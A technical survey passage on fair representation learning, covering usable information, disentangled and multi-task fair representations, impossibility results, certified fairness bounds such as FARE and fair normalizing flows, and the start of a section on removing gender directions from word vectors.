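One reply to the theorem is that information matters only if a realistic user can extract it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea and illustrates it with an encrypted message. In theory, the message contains as much information as the original text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing from it.

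Let V be the set of models that a user can train. H_V(S | Z) is the lowest average loss, −log f(S | Z), that any model f in V achieves when predicting S from Z. H_V(S) is the lowest loss without Z. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | Z)

If V contains every possible model, this quantity equals the ordinary mutual information. For a smaller V it can be lower, and processing the data, for example by decrypting it, can increase the quantity. It is also easier to measure than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error when it is estimated from a sample, and this limit is small if the sample is large and the models in V are not too complex.

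In the example with four codes, S alternates as Z increases, so logistic regression can extract almost no usable information about S. A decision tree with cutoffs at 0.0005, 0.4 and 0.7618 identifies everyone's group, so the usable information is at its maximum for that model.

A limit on usable information also limits unfairness, but only for users whose models are in V. Suppose V includes the model that assigns one probability of S = 1 to everyone a bank accepts and another to everyone it rejects. Then I_V(Z → S) is at least the information that the bank's decisions contain about S, so the earlier bound on the parity gap holds with I_V(Z → S) in place of I(Z;S). If the bank's model is outside V, this bound is not guaranteed.

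Xu and colleagues tested how much the choice of V matters on Adult, German credit and Heritage Health. They used each of three kinds of model as both adversary and attacker: a weighted average over training examples, a two-layer network and a three-layer network. Encoders usually leaked least to the kind of model they had trained against. In one case, an encoder trained against the weighted average let a two-layer network predict S with an AUC of 0.857, meaning that 85.7% of the time the network scored a random member of one group above a random member of the other. With an AUC that high, some cutoff on the score must produce a parity gap of at least 46 percentage points.

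The reply therefore weakens the theorem more than the experiments. Information in the tenth decimal place may never matter to a lender, but Elazar and Goldberg's attackers were ordinary small networks, and Cerrato and colleagues' attacker was an off-the-shelf tool. Chouldechova and Roth point out that users with stronger models are also a problem for auditors and regulators who have to certify that a representation is fair. Cryptographers also assume a limited attacker, but one with far more computing power than it takes to train a two-layer network.

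## 2019 to 2021: one representation for many tasks, and what it cannot guarantee

Even an encoder that stops every attacker from recovering group membership does so for only one protected attribute and one population. Under equalized odds, it also does so for only one label. Zemel and colleagues had hoped to make any later classifier fair, and LAFTR had reduced unfairness on ten tasks it was not trained for. From 2019, several teams tried to cover more attributes, tasks and definitions of fairness, and in 2021 another team proved limits on what any such method can achieve.

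### Dropping attributes on demand

One lender may need parity by sex, and another by sex and age together. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, wanted a single representation to serve both. Their model, FFVAE, is a variational autoencoder with a representation in two parts. The part b contains one number b_j for each protected attribute a_j, and z contains everything else. Training maximizes

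E[log p(x | z, b) + α · log p(a | b)] − γ · KL(q(z, b) ‖ q(z) · Π_j q(b_j)) − KL(q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b))

The first term rewards reconstruction of the record. The α term rewards each b_j for predicting its own attribute, and the γ term penalizes any dependence between z and the separate b_j. The last term is the usual autoencoder penalty. A user who needs parity for sex deletes the number for sex, and one who needs parity for combinations of sex and age deletes both numbers. After training, the encoder no longer requires anyone's attributes as input.

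Deleting b_j removes all information about its attribute only if b_j captures that attribute completely. If b_j predicts sex imperfectly, z can contain further information about sex and still be independent of b_j. When the protected attributes are correlated, the aim of capturing each one completely also conflicts with the aim of keeping the b_j independent of each other. If b₁ determined race, b₂ determined income and the two numbers were independent, race and income would have to be independent too.

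Creager and colleagues first tested FFVAE on synthetic images in which an object's shape was correlated with its horizontal position. New classifiers had to predict the position without favoring a shape. Deleting the number for shape removed almost the entire parity gap with very little loss of accuracy, while other autoencoders reduced the gap by no more than about 0.05. On records of 1,994 neighborhoods, with three partly correlated attributes, FFVAE was generally more accurate than the alternatives at a given gap, but not for every combination of attributes. On CelebA, neither FFVAE nor the autoencoder they compared it with was consistently better. Classifiers trained on the average encoding of each CelebA photograph, instead of a random draw, were more accurate but much less fair. Averaging repeated draws could undo part of the protection in the same way, as with the 2013 prototypes.

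*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) gives broader support for separating the sources of variation in the data. Across many representations and datasets, better separation was associated with fairer predictions, even after accounting for differences in accuracy. This is a correlation across trained models, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular model with good separation will be fair.

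### Learning from many related tasks

Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations*, train on a set of related tasks to prepare for new ones. In one of their datasets, each task is to predict exam scores at a different school. All tasks share a linear encoder Z = Aᵀx, and each task t has its own weights for turning Z into a prediction. Let c_t be the difference between the two groups' average records in task t. The encoder must satisfy

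Aᵀc_t = 0 for every training task t

The groups then have the same average Z in each training task. As in the 2013 model, this equalizes average linear scores but does not guarantee parity once a user applies a threshold. With many tasks, the differences c_t may point in so many directions that only A = 0, a useless encoder, meets the condition exactly. Oneto and colleagues suggest allowing a small tolerance in that case.

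They also prove a bound for new tasks drawn at random from the same source as the training tasks. The expected squared difference between the groups' average Z exceeds its average on the training tasks by at most a margin that shrinks as the number of tasks grows, which is a reason to expect more tasks to help. With 139 tasks and 22 inputs, as in the school data, and 95% confidence, one part of the margin alone is 7.8. The squared difference can never exceed 4 under the theorem's scaling, so the bound guarantees nothing at this size.

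The experiments are more encouraging. The researchers trained the encoder on all tasks but one, froze it, and fitted new weights to part of the remaining task. Gender was the protected attribute. The gap in this table is the difference between the groups in the probability of predicting each possible value, averaged over all values.

| Data for the new task | Gap without constraint | Gap with constraint | Error without constraint | Error with constraint |
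|---|---|---|---|---|
| School exam scores | 0.088 | 0.022 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| University grades | 0.075 | 0.015 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Film ratings | 0.128 | 0.016 | 18.2 | 20.3 |

Averaging over the five possible film ratings makes the gaps look small. The total variation distance between the groups' predictions is 2.5 times the average gap shown, so it fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Linear versions of LAFTR and of Edwards and Storkey's model left average gaps of 0.029 to 0.044 on the same new tasks.

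### Several definitions of fairness at once

Decisions based on an invariant representation always satisfy demographic parity, but they can violate equalized odds as badly as possible. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan. Let Z = 1 for repayers in group 0 and defaulters in group 1, and Z = 0 for everyone else. Half of each group has Z = 1, so Z is independent of S. But a bank that lends only to applicants with Z = 1 approves every repayer in group 0 and none in group 1.

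This Z is also useless for predicting repayment, and Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, show that the two defects are connected. They use two numbers:

- α is the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z.
- β is 1 minus the distance between the distributions of Z for people with Y = 0 and people with Y = 1. It is zero when Z identifies Y perfectly.

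If both are zero, every classifier on Z satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. Y is then a function of Z, so S is independent of Z and Y together, and therefore of Z within each label. Unfairness is also zero under three measures of calibration, which compare how scores relate to true labels across groups.

When α and β are small but not zero, linear programs can compute the worst possible unfairness under each definition, which grows at most in proportion to the larger of the two. α and β cannot both be zero if base rates differ. If Z is invariant and two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, Shen and colleagues' formula gives a minimum β of 0.09. The lending policies compared earlier for these base rates imply a higher minimum of 0.27.

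In the experiments, the encoder learned to reconstruct records under an MMD penalty, without using labels. On Adult, an attacker's balanced accuracy in predicting gender fell from 84.6% to 57.3%. The parity gap of new income classifiers fell from 0.177 to 0.029, but their balanced accuracy also fell, from 81.1% to 68.1%. The computed upper limit on the equal-opportunity gap was 1, the largest possible value, although the measured gap was only 0.038.

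The limits were more useful on images of objects with independent colors, shapes and sizes, where color was the protected attribute. They capped the equal-opportunity gap at 0.11 to 0.34, depending on the task, and the measured gaps were about 0.01 or less. FFVAE did badly in the same test because an attacker could still predict color with 95.8% balanced accuracy.

Shen and colleagues calculated α from the success of an attacker, so these limits are not guaranteed to hold against a stronger one. An owner also doesn't know β for a task that a user hasn't chosen yet.

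### Three kinds of data user

*Impossibility results for fair representations*, written by Lechner, Ben-David and two colleagues, defines the fairness of a representation by what its user wants:

- A malicious user is the hostile user that Madras and colleagues described. Protection requires every classifier on Z to be fair.
- An accuracy-driven user is their indifferent user, who cares only about accuracy. Protection requires every classifier with the lowest achievable error on Z to be fair.
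- A fairness-driven user wants decisions that are both accurate and fair. Z must allow at least one such classifier.

Most of the paper's impossibility results concern the malicious user. A revised version, *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022), keeps only the malicious and accuracy-driven users.

### Every useful classifier is unfair to some population

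The simplest result concerns demographic parity. If both groups have members and a classifier accepts some people and rejects others, it must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. Suppose it accepts Ann and rejects Bob, who both belong to group 0. Anyone in group 1 then forms such a pair with Bob if the classifier accepts them, or with Ann if it rejects them.

If half of a population are accepted members of one group and half are rejected members of the other, the acceptance rates are 100% and 0%, a parity gap of 1. Any representation with at least two codes allows a classifier that accepts some people and rejects others, so it cannot guarantee parity for every population. A similar construction shows that it cannot guarantee equalized odds either, even if everyone's true label stays the same.

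Lechner and co-authors illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. They argue that the new ratio matters for parity, but a change in group sizes alone is harmless, because parity compares rates within each group. The danger is a change in who applies from each group. Suppose a bank accepts everyone with code 1:

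| Applicants | Group 0 with code 1 | Group 1 with code 1 | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population used to build the encoder | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Branch A, different group sizes only | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Branch B, different applicants within each group | 70% | 40% | 0.30 |
| Population in the proof | 100% | 0% | 1 |

Branch B might be near a large employer whose well-paid staff belong mostly to group 0. The encoder and the bank's rule are the same in every row.

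The proof assumes that the encoder always gives the same person the same code. A randomized encoder can limit the gap for every population, but only by severely restricting the decisions that can be based on the codes. The worst gap is then the largest total variation distance between the code distributions of any two people from different groups. To keep it below 0.1, the owner must ensure that the chances of approval for any two such people differ by less than 0.1, however different their finances.

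### Two tasks in the same population

Holding the population fixed solves the problem for demographic parity but not for equalized odds. Suppose two tasks have different labels in the same population, and base rates differ between the groups in at least one task. Then no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks while forcing every classifier that uses it to satisfy equalized odds for both.

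To see why, call the labels Y₁ and Y₂ and suppose such a Z exists. A user can compute both labels from Z, so each label is a possible classifier for the other task. Equalized odds in the second task then requires Y₁ to be independent of S among people with the same Y₂. The first task requires the same with the labels swapped.

Each group's members fall into a two-by-two table, with rows for Y₁ and columns for Y₂. One condition fixes the proportions within each column, and the other fixes them within each row. Together they determine the whole table, so it must be the same for both groups. The groups then have equal base rates in each task, which contradicts the assumption.

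The argument fails if the occupied cells share no row or column. This happens when the labels are identical or exact opposites, such as "will repay" and "will default". The 2021 theorem did not exclude opposite labels, but Lechner and Ben-David exclude them in the revised version.

For example, suppose 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 repay their loans, and half of each group make an insurance claim, regardless of repayment. If Z contains both outcomes, a bank can predict repayment perfectly and an insurer can predict claims perfectly. But if the insurer secretly selects customers by loan repayment, it accepts 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 among people who will never claim.

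An insurer that seeks accuracy would use the information about claims and satisfy equalized odds, so the theorem's limit applies to protection against malicious users. The theorem also assumes perfect accuracy. Lechner and Ben-David leave open how much accuracy an owner must give up to limit unfairness on two tasks.

Even for one task, no representation can guarantee predictive rate parity unless the groups have equal base rates. This criterion requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of a positive label in each group. A user of the representation can always approve everyone, and the chance of a positive label among those approved is then each group's base rate.

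### One feature with opposite effects

A data owner might instead try to find and remove unfair features. US "ban the box" policies do this by barring employers from using criminal history. Lechner and co-authors prove that the effect of a feature depends on which other features are present.

An extra feature can increase the worst unfairness a malicious user could cause, but never reduce it. Two features that are harmless separately can together reveal group membership completely, as in the earlier example with income and savings. When the user is aiming for accuracy, an extra feature can either increase or reduce unfairness.

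A small example based on their proof shows both effects. Each group has 10 people who would repay. The existing features correctly distinguish repayers from defaulters, except in one or two clusters of people with identical feature values. Each cluster contains three defaulters and two repayers, so the most accurate decision is to reject all five. The repayers in the first cluster belong to group 0, and those in the second belong to group 1. A new feature separates repayers from defaulters in the first cluster only.

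| Clusters present | Repayers rejected without the feature | Repayers rejected with it |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 20% of group 0, 0% of group 1 | 0% of both |
| Both | 20% of both | 0% of group 0, 20% of group 1 |

With one cluster, the feature removes the gap. With two clusters, it creates a gap of 20 percentage points, although it makes no repayer worse off. An auditor who examined only the feature could not predict either outcome.

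### Limited changes in the population

These proofs are consistent with the earlier guarantees, which hold for the population on which the owner has made Z invariant. Lechner and Ben-David object that papers often leave that population unspecified. Zemel and colleagues, for instance, wrote of a "random element" of each group without saying which people they meant.

Creager and colleagues ended their paper with two open questions, about other fairness criteria and changes in the data. Lechner and Ben-David think the answer to both is no. For changing data, this is true only if the representation must withstand every possible change. In their proof, they choose the population after seeing the classifier, and they acknowledge that such an extreme selection of applicants is unlikely in practice.

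A limited change does limited damage. Let δ₀ and δ₁ be the total variation distances between each group's old and new distributions of Z. By the triangle inequality, every classifier on Z satisfies

new parity gap ≤ TV(P₀, P₁) + δ₀ + δ₁

At branch B, the groups' distributions started at a distance of zero and shifted by 0.2 and 0.1, and the gap reached the limit of 0.3. If an owner had proved a distance of 0.05 and could rule out shifts above 0.03 in either group, they could promise a gap of at most 0.11 (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.03).

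Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) prove a more general version for a given classifier in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. If unfairness can grow no faster than a known rate as each group's data change, the new unfairness is at most the old unfairness plus the sum, over the groups, of that rate times the size of the group's change. The bound applies to several definitions of fairness and does not require a model of why the population changed.

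Under what Chen and colleagues call label shift, base rates change, but the distribution of features within each label and group does not. The distribution of Z within each label and group also stays the same, so conditional invariance still holds, and every classifier on Z still satisfies equalized odds. Demographic parity may no longer hold. If a classifier approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in a group, a fall in that group's base rate from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers its approval rate by 7 percentage points.

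Under covariate shift, the mix of records changes, while the chance of a positive label for a given record and group stays the same. This can break both kinds of invariance. Chen and colleagues trained income classifiers on US census data from 2014 and applied them to people in the same states in 2018. They found that such a change can widen the parity gap while lowering accuracy. Later researchers tested fairness under shift on medical images.

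All these bounds require knowing how far the population might shift. Oneto and colleagues avoid specifying a limit by assuming that new tasks resemble a random selection of old ones, but a bank entering an unfamiliar market can't be sure that this holds. Chen and colleagues review other methods that adapt the classifier to the new population, typically by assuming covariate shift and using unlabeled data from it.

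Lechner and Ben-David recommend that every claim about a fair representation state the tasks and populations it covers. They also show that, when a representation has finitely many codes, one can use a labeled sample of the new population to estimate limits on violations of equalized odds. Small samples make such checks unreliable, even for demographic parity. If exactly half of each group in the wider population had code 1, random samples of 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other would still show an average gap of about 0.08 in the proportion with that code.

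## From 2017: certificates that cover every downstream classifier

Even if one attacker fails to predict group membership S, a better one may succeed. Balunović and colleagues showed this on the Adult dataset with three encoders they had trained against adversaries. They attacked LAFTR with a larger network than its adversary, and they attacked the other two after a simple preprocessing step. The table shows how accurately the attackers predicted gender, compared with 50% for guessing.

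| Encoder | Accuracy on income | Attackers like the training adversary | Other attackers | Proven maximum for any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | None |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | None |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | None |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.4% | Not applicable | 59.6% | 61.1% |

MaxEnt-ARL would have passed a test that used only the kind of adversary it was trained against. The limit in the last column comes from a proof rather than an attack.

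### What a certificate must state

A certificate is a proven upper bound on the unfairness of every downstream classifier. It has to specify the measure of unfairness, the population, the confidence level and the classifiers it covers. A 95% confidence level means that if the owner repeated the whole procedure on fresh samples, the bound would be too low at most 5% of the time, not that 5% of users can exceed it.

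In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) listed the requirements for a practical certificate. It must hold with high probability for the owner's finite dataset, not just on average or in the limit of infinite data. It must assume nothing about the data distribution or the model the user will train. On real data, it must also be below 1, the largest possible parity gap. They found that no earlier method met all these requirements. For example, LAFTR's theorem needs an optimal adversary, and Feng and colleagues' guarantee covers only scores that change gradually with Z.

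### Bounds for an untrusted user

To use the bound that McNamara and colleagues proved in 2017, 1 minus twice the lowest balanced error in predicting S, the owner must know, for each value of Z, whether group 1 is more common there than in the whole population. A small estimation error can reverse the answer, so they also derived a smoother bound from H(S | Z), the uncertainty about S that remains once Z is known:

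gap ≤ 1 − h⁻¹(H(S | Z)) / max(P(S = 0), P(S = 1))

Here h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no variable with probability p, and h⁻¹ is its inverse, taking values of at most ½. In the example with three codes and equal groups, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.24 on the gap, while the true maximum is 0.2. The bound is much weaker for unequal groups. If one group makes up 10% of people and Z is perfectly invariant, the bound is still 0.89.

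Their bound for the 80 percent rule depends on η, the highest value of P(S = 1 | Z = z) for any z:

selection rate in group 0 / selection rate in group 1 ≥ P(S = 1) · (1 − η) / (P(S = 0) · η)

In the same example, η is 2/3 and the lowest possible ratio is 0.5. A bank gets this ratio by accepting only code 3, which selects 20% of group 0 and 40% of group 1.

These bounds are exact for a known population, but a data owner has only a sample. In experiments on Adult and COMPAS, McNamara and colleagues used a small neural network to estimate the worst gap. The estimated gap fell as they put more weight on hiding S, while predictions of Y became only slightly worse. These estimates are not certificates, because a trained network can miss information about S that remains in the representation. McNamara and colleagues left guarantees for finite samples to future work.

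### The price of not trusting the user

McNamara and colleagues also limited the cost of mistrust, the extra loss compared with a trusted party that works from the original data. Their encoder returns a record in the same format as the original, and

cost ≤ (l_Y + λ · l_S) · (average distance between a record and its representation)

The constants l_Y and l_S limit how much the probabilities of Y = 1 and S = 1 can change per unit of distance between records, and λ is the weight on unfairness. With l_Y = 0.5, l_S = 0.2, λ = 1 and an average distance of 0.1, the cost is at most 0.07. An encoder that barely changes the records therefore has a low cost, but it may hide little information about group membership.

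McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, traced both the costs and the benefits to the encoder, which restricts what all users can do equally, whether or not they are hostile.

Maio and Chaintreau (2020), in *Incentives Needed for Low-Cost Fair Lateral Data Reuse*, showed that the price can rise with the number of users. If there is only one user, and the owner knows their task, the owner can work out the best decisions that satisfy parity and release just those. Invariance then costs nothing beyond the cost of parity itself. With two users this can fail, as in a population of four people:

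| Person | Group | Lender should accept | Insurer should accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0 | No | No |
| C | 1 | Yes | No |
| D | 1 | No | Yes |

Perfect decisions satisfy parity for both companies. But an invariant encoder that always gives a person the same code must pair each member of group 0 with a member of group 1, or merge all four. If it pairs A with C and B with D, the lender can decide perfectly, but the insurer makes the wrong decision for two people. The other pairing has the reverse effect. When Maio and Chaintreau assigned the correct decisions at random, the expected loss from parity grew in proportion to the number of users, while the extra loss from invariance grew exponentially.

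They suggest a weaker protection, in which the owner releases data that make the fair decision the most profitable one. This can recover the extra cost, but it doesn't stop a user who is willing to lose money to discriminate.

### Fair normalizing flows

To compute the total variation distance for a continuous Z, an owner needs its density in each group. With an ordinary network this is intractable, because many records can lead to the same Z. Balunović and colleagues instead used normalizing flows, which are neural networks designed to be invertible. If p_a(x) is the density of records in group a, and f_a is that group's encoder, the density of Z is

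log p_Z(z) = log p_a(f_a⁻¹(z)) + log |det(∂f_a⁻¹(z)/∂z)|

The last term corrects for stretching. For instance, if an encoder doubles every distance along a single feature, the density halves.

A single invertible encoder would preserve all information about S, but with a separate encoder for each group, people from different groups can receive the same Z. Suppose group 0 has clusters of people around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), group 1 has clusters around (−3, −3) and (3, −3), and the label is positive when both coordinates have the same sign. Reversing both signs for everyone in group 1 gives the groups identical distributions, and the sign of the first coordinate then predicts the label almost perfectly. Adversarial training rarely hid the group in this example across 100 runs from different random starts. However, using separate encoders requires the owner to know S for every new person.

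Training minimizes

γ · [KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) + KL(P₁ ‖ P₀)] + (1 − γ) · (prediction loss)

The divergences replace the total variation distance, which is hard to minimize by gradient descent. Their sum is at least four times the squared distance, so making the sum small also makes the distance small.

After training, the best guesser picks the group with the higher density at z. The owner applies this rule to samples from both groups to estimate the distance. By Balunović and colleagues' formula, about 3,500 people per group are enough to ensure with 95% confidence that the estimate is no more than 0.05 below the true distance, and about 87,000 are enough for 0.01. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, because the known densities determine the guesser in advance.

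For categorical records, the invertible encoders with the smallest distance match records by how common they are. If three kinds of record have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group 0, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in group 1, matching the most common kind in each group, then the second most common, then the third, reduces the distance to zero. This may pair typical repayers in one group with typical defaulters in the other. An alternative mapping matches only records with the same predicted label, and the owner can choose between the two mappings at random to trade fairness against accuracy.

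On Adult, the 61.1% limit on attackers corresponds to a maximum parity gap of 0.22, and accuracy was about 1.6 percentage points lower than with the adversarial methods. On Heritage Health, one classifier's parity gap fell from 0.39 to 0.08, and its accuracy fell by 3.9%. The trade-off was worse on Crime, a dataset of US communities in which S and Y are closely related. Reducing the distance from 1.00 to 0.53 lowered accuracy from 85% to 83%, but reducing it to 0.23 lowered accuracy to 69%.

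In all these experiments, Balunović and colleagues had to estimate the density of the records, so the proof covers the estimated distribution. They dropped uninformative features to make the estimation easier. On the real data, the neural networks they trained as attackers stayed within the limits, which is encouraging but is again evidence from particular attackers.

### A certificate for four cells

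An encoder with finitely many codes avoids this problem, because the owner can count people instead of estimating a density. Suppose the encoder assigns everyone to one of four cells, and the owner counts 1,000 people from each group who played no part in building it:

| Cell | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 350 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 230 | −0.03 |
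| 4 | 100 | 120 | −0.02 |

The estimated distance is half of 0.10, or 0.05. The true distance may be larger, so the certificate needs a margin. One way to calculate it is the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality, which limits how far the shares in a sample are likely to be from the true shares. If there are k cells and n people per group, and each group's estimate may fail with a probability of 2.5%, then with 95% confidence

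distance ≤ estimate + 2 · √((k · ln 2 + ln 40) / (2n))

With four cells and 1,000 people per group, the margin is 0.114 and the certificate is 0.164. No classifier on these codes, however hostile its owner, has a larger parity gap in that population, unless the sample was one of the unlucky 5%. The next table shows the certificate for other sizes, if the estimated distance stays at 0.05:

| People per group | 4 cells | 16 cells | 64 cells |
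|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.164 | 0.222 | 0.360 |
| 10,000 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.148 |
| 100,000 | 0.061 | 0.067 | 0.081 |

Ten times as much data divides the margin by about 3.2. More cells widen it because there are more shares to estimate.

This margin is wider than necessary because it also covers overestimates of the distance. A one-sided margin only has to cover the set of cells that a hostile user would accept. Because that set depends on the population and not on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln 20 / n), or 0.055 for 1,000 people per group, and a certificate of 0.105. That margin doesn't depend on k, but extra cells still raise the certificate because chance differences between the samples add up. If two identical groups were spread evenly over 64 cells, the distance between samples of 1,000 from each would average about 0.14.

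### FARE's decision trees

FARE, the method of Jovanović and colleagues, builds the cells with a decision tree. The tree sorts people by a series of tests, such as whether their income is below some threshold, and everyone who reaches the same leaf receives the same code. It chooses each test to minimize the average over the resulting leaves of

(1 − γ) · G_Y + γ · (0.5 − G_S)

where G = 2p(1 − p) measures how mixed a leaf is, with p the share of people in it who have Y = 1 or S = 1. At γ = 0.5, a leaf with 90% repayers and equal numbers from both groups scores 0.09. If 90% of its members came from one group, it would score 0.25.

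The certificate starts from the balanced accuracy of the best guesser, written as an average over leaves:

Σ_i P(leaf i) · max( P(S = 0 | leaf i) / (2 · P(S = 0)), P(S = 1 | leaf i) / (2 · P(S = 1)) )

Each probability is unknown, so the owner finds cautious limits in three steps:

1. Estimate the groups' shares of the population from the training data. This is safe because the encoder has no effect on group sizes.
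2. Estimate the mix of groups in each leaf from separate validation data.
3. Estimate the average over leaves from a test set.

The first two steps use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give reliable limits on a proportion even for small counts, and the third uses Hoeffding's inequality. The steps may fail with probabilities of 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%, totaling 5%. If the resulting limit on balanced accuracy is B, the certificate is 2B − 1. If all three datasets had the four-cell counts above, the certificate would be about 0.25, so the same codes could support tighter certificates.

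Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on Heritage Health, with age as S, and on ACSIncome, with sex as S. ACSIncome consists of US census records, and its label is whether a person's income is above $50,000. It has about 166,000 training records for California and 1.4 million for the whole country. Classifiers trained on the output of the best FARE encoders were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than classifiers trained on the original data. The certificates were tighter on the national data than on the Californian data. Building an encoder took seconds, while other methods took minutes or hours.

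In a further comparison, they varied the maximum number of leaves under different settings. The fairness-focused setting also reserved more people for the certificate.

| Maximum leaves | Fairness-focused: accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate | Accuracy-focused: accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 77.3% | 0.007 | 0.041 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
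| 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

A certificate can be far above the measured gap without being loose, because the gap is measured on only one classifier. On Heritage Health, a representation with a certificate of 0.391 gave a gap of 0.262 with the usual classifier. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on it, half of them to discriminate as much as possible. Some were considerably more unfair than the usual classifier, but all their gaps stayed below 0.391.

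The certificates were less useful when the researchers reused representations to predict five groups of medical conditions. In one case, a classifier had a parity gap of at most 0.05, but the certificate was 0.57. In another, lowering the certificate from 0.55 to 0.12 reduced accuracy from 74.4% to 69.5%.

### Choosing the gap and the confidence level

With FARE, the owner builds an encoder and then learns what it can certify. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, reversed the order. In their method, FRG, the owner first sets a tolerated gap ε and a failure probability δ. The procedure then has four steps:

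1. Set aside part of the data for a final test. In the experiments, this was 10% of the training data.
2. On the rest, train a variational autoencoder to reconstruct the records while keeping its predicted test result within ε. After each change to the encoder, an adversary receives between one and ten training updates.
3. Train an adversary on the chosen encoder's output to predict S.
4. Apply this adversary to the people set aside, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the groups in how often it predicts S = 1. Release the encoder if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

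An owner who gets no solution must not keep trying new encoders on the same test data. If each unfair encoder has a 10% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten will pass is about 65%. The same problem affects an owner who computes FARE certificates for many trees and publishes only the lowest.

Luo and colleagues ran FRG 20 times for each setting on Adult, Heritage Health and Californian census data, with δ = 0.1. On Adult, they tried values of ε from 0.04 to 0.16. FRG exceeded the tolerated gap in at most 10% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Most of the six other methods exceeded the gap more often. FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε, and FRG's representations tended to give better predictions.

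However, FRG's theorem, like LAFTR's, assumes an optimal adversary, while its test limits the gap only for the adversary that was trained. The confidence level therefore accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that a better adversary exists. FARE's limits are larger but cover that adversary too, so comparing the two methods' limits is misleading. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and considered upper bounds based on mutual information, which would avoid it, but found them too loose to be practical. They also used a t-test for the interval, which is only approximately valid and needs a large sample.

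### Certificates for individual fairness

A certificate for individual fairness covers one person and everyone similar to them. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020) divides the proof between the data owner and the user. For a given person, the owner computes a region of Z that contains the representations of all similar people and passes it to the user, who then has to prove that their own classifier makes the same decision throughout that region. The method increased the number of people with a certificate by up to 72.6% compared with ordinary representation learning. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021), Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues extended certificates to images by using a generative model to find similar people, and reported increases of up to 90%.

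These certificates depend on the user's cooperation, unlike a limit on the total variation distance. They also need a definition of who counts as similar, a problem Dwork and colleagues faced in 2011.

### What voids a certificate

**Wrong density estimates.** If the estimated density of each group's records is within 0.1 of the true density in total variation, the true distance between the groups' representations can exceed the estimated distance by up to 0.2. The limit of 0.22 on Adult would then become 0.42. Balunović and colleagues note that the exact error is often impossible to compute and that the effects of poor estimates are largely unexplored.

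A certificate for last year's applicants is not guaranteed to hold for this year's unless the data owner can put an upper bound on how far the groups have shifted. Jovanović and colleagues found that FARE's results became somewhat worse when they trained its tree on Californian records from 2015 and tested it on records from 2016.

Records that are not independent can make the margin too small. Copying every record in the four-cell example ten times would shrink it from 0.114 to 0.036 without adding any information. A dataset with many records per person can have the same effect by accident.

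Joining extra features to Z can reveal S, even when those features are themselves an invariant representation. With Maio and Chaintreau's four people, one owner could release the pairs A–C and B–D, and another the pairs A–D and B–C. A company that obtains both can identify every person, and therefore everyone's group.

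## 2016 to 2026: removing protected attributes from word vectors and language models

An owner who works with text usually starts from a language model that someone else has already trained. Retraining it against an adversary would be expensive and would require a main prediction task, which an owner of general-purpose vectors may not have. Researchers therefore leave the model as it is and edit the vectors it produces. They look for a function r that turns each vector Z into a new vector r(Z), removes information about S and otherwise changes Z as little as possible. This is usually called concept erasure.

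### The gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 300-dimensional word vectors learned from Google News articles. They generated 150 pairs of words whose vectors differ in roughly the same way as those of "she" and "he", and showed each pair to ten US crowd workers. At least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the pairs, such as "sewing" and "carpentry".

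They calculated a gender direction g, like the one Zhang and colleagues later used, from ten pairs of words such as she and he. This single direction accounts for most of the variation in the differences between the paired words. The first step of their edit removes g from every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescales the result to length 1:

w ← (w − (w·g) g) / ‖w − (w·g) g‖

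The second step makes gendered pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical except along g, where they get equal and opposite values. "Babysit" is then equally close to both. This step also erases useful differences, such as the legal sense of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation", which "grandmother" lacks.

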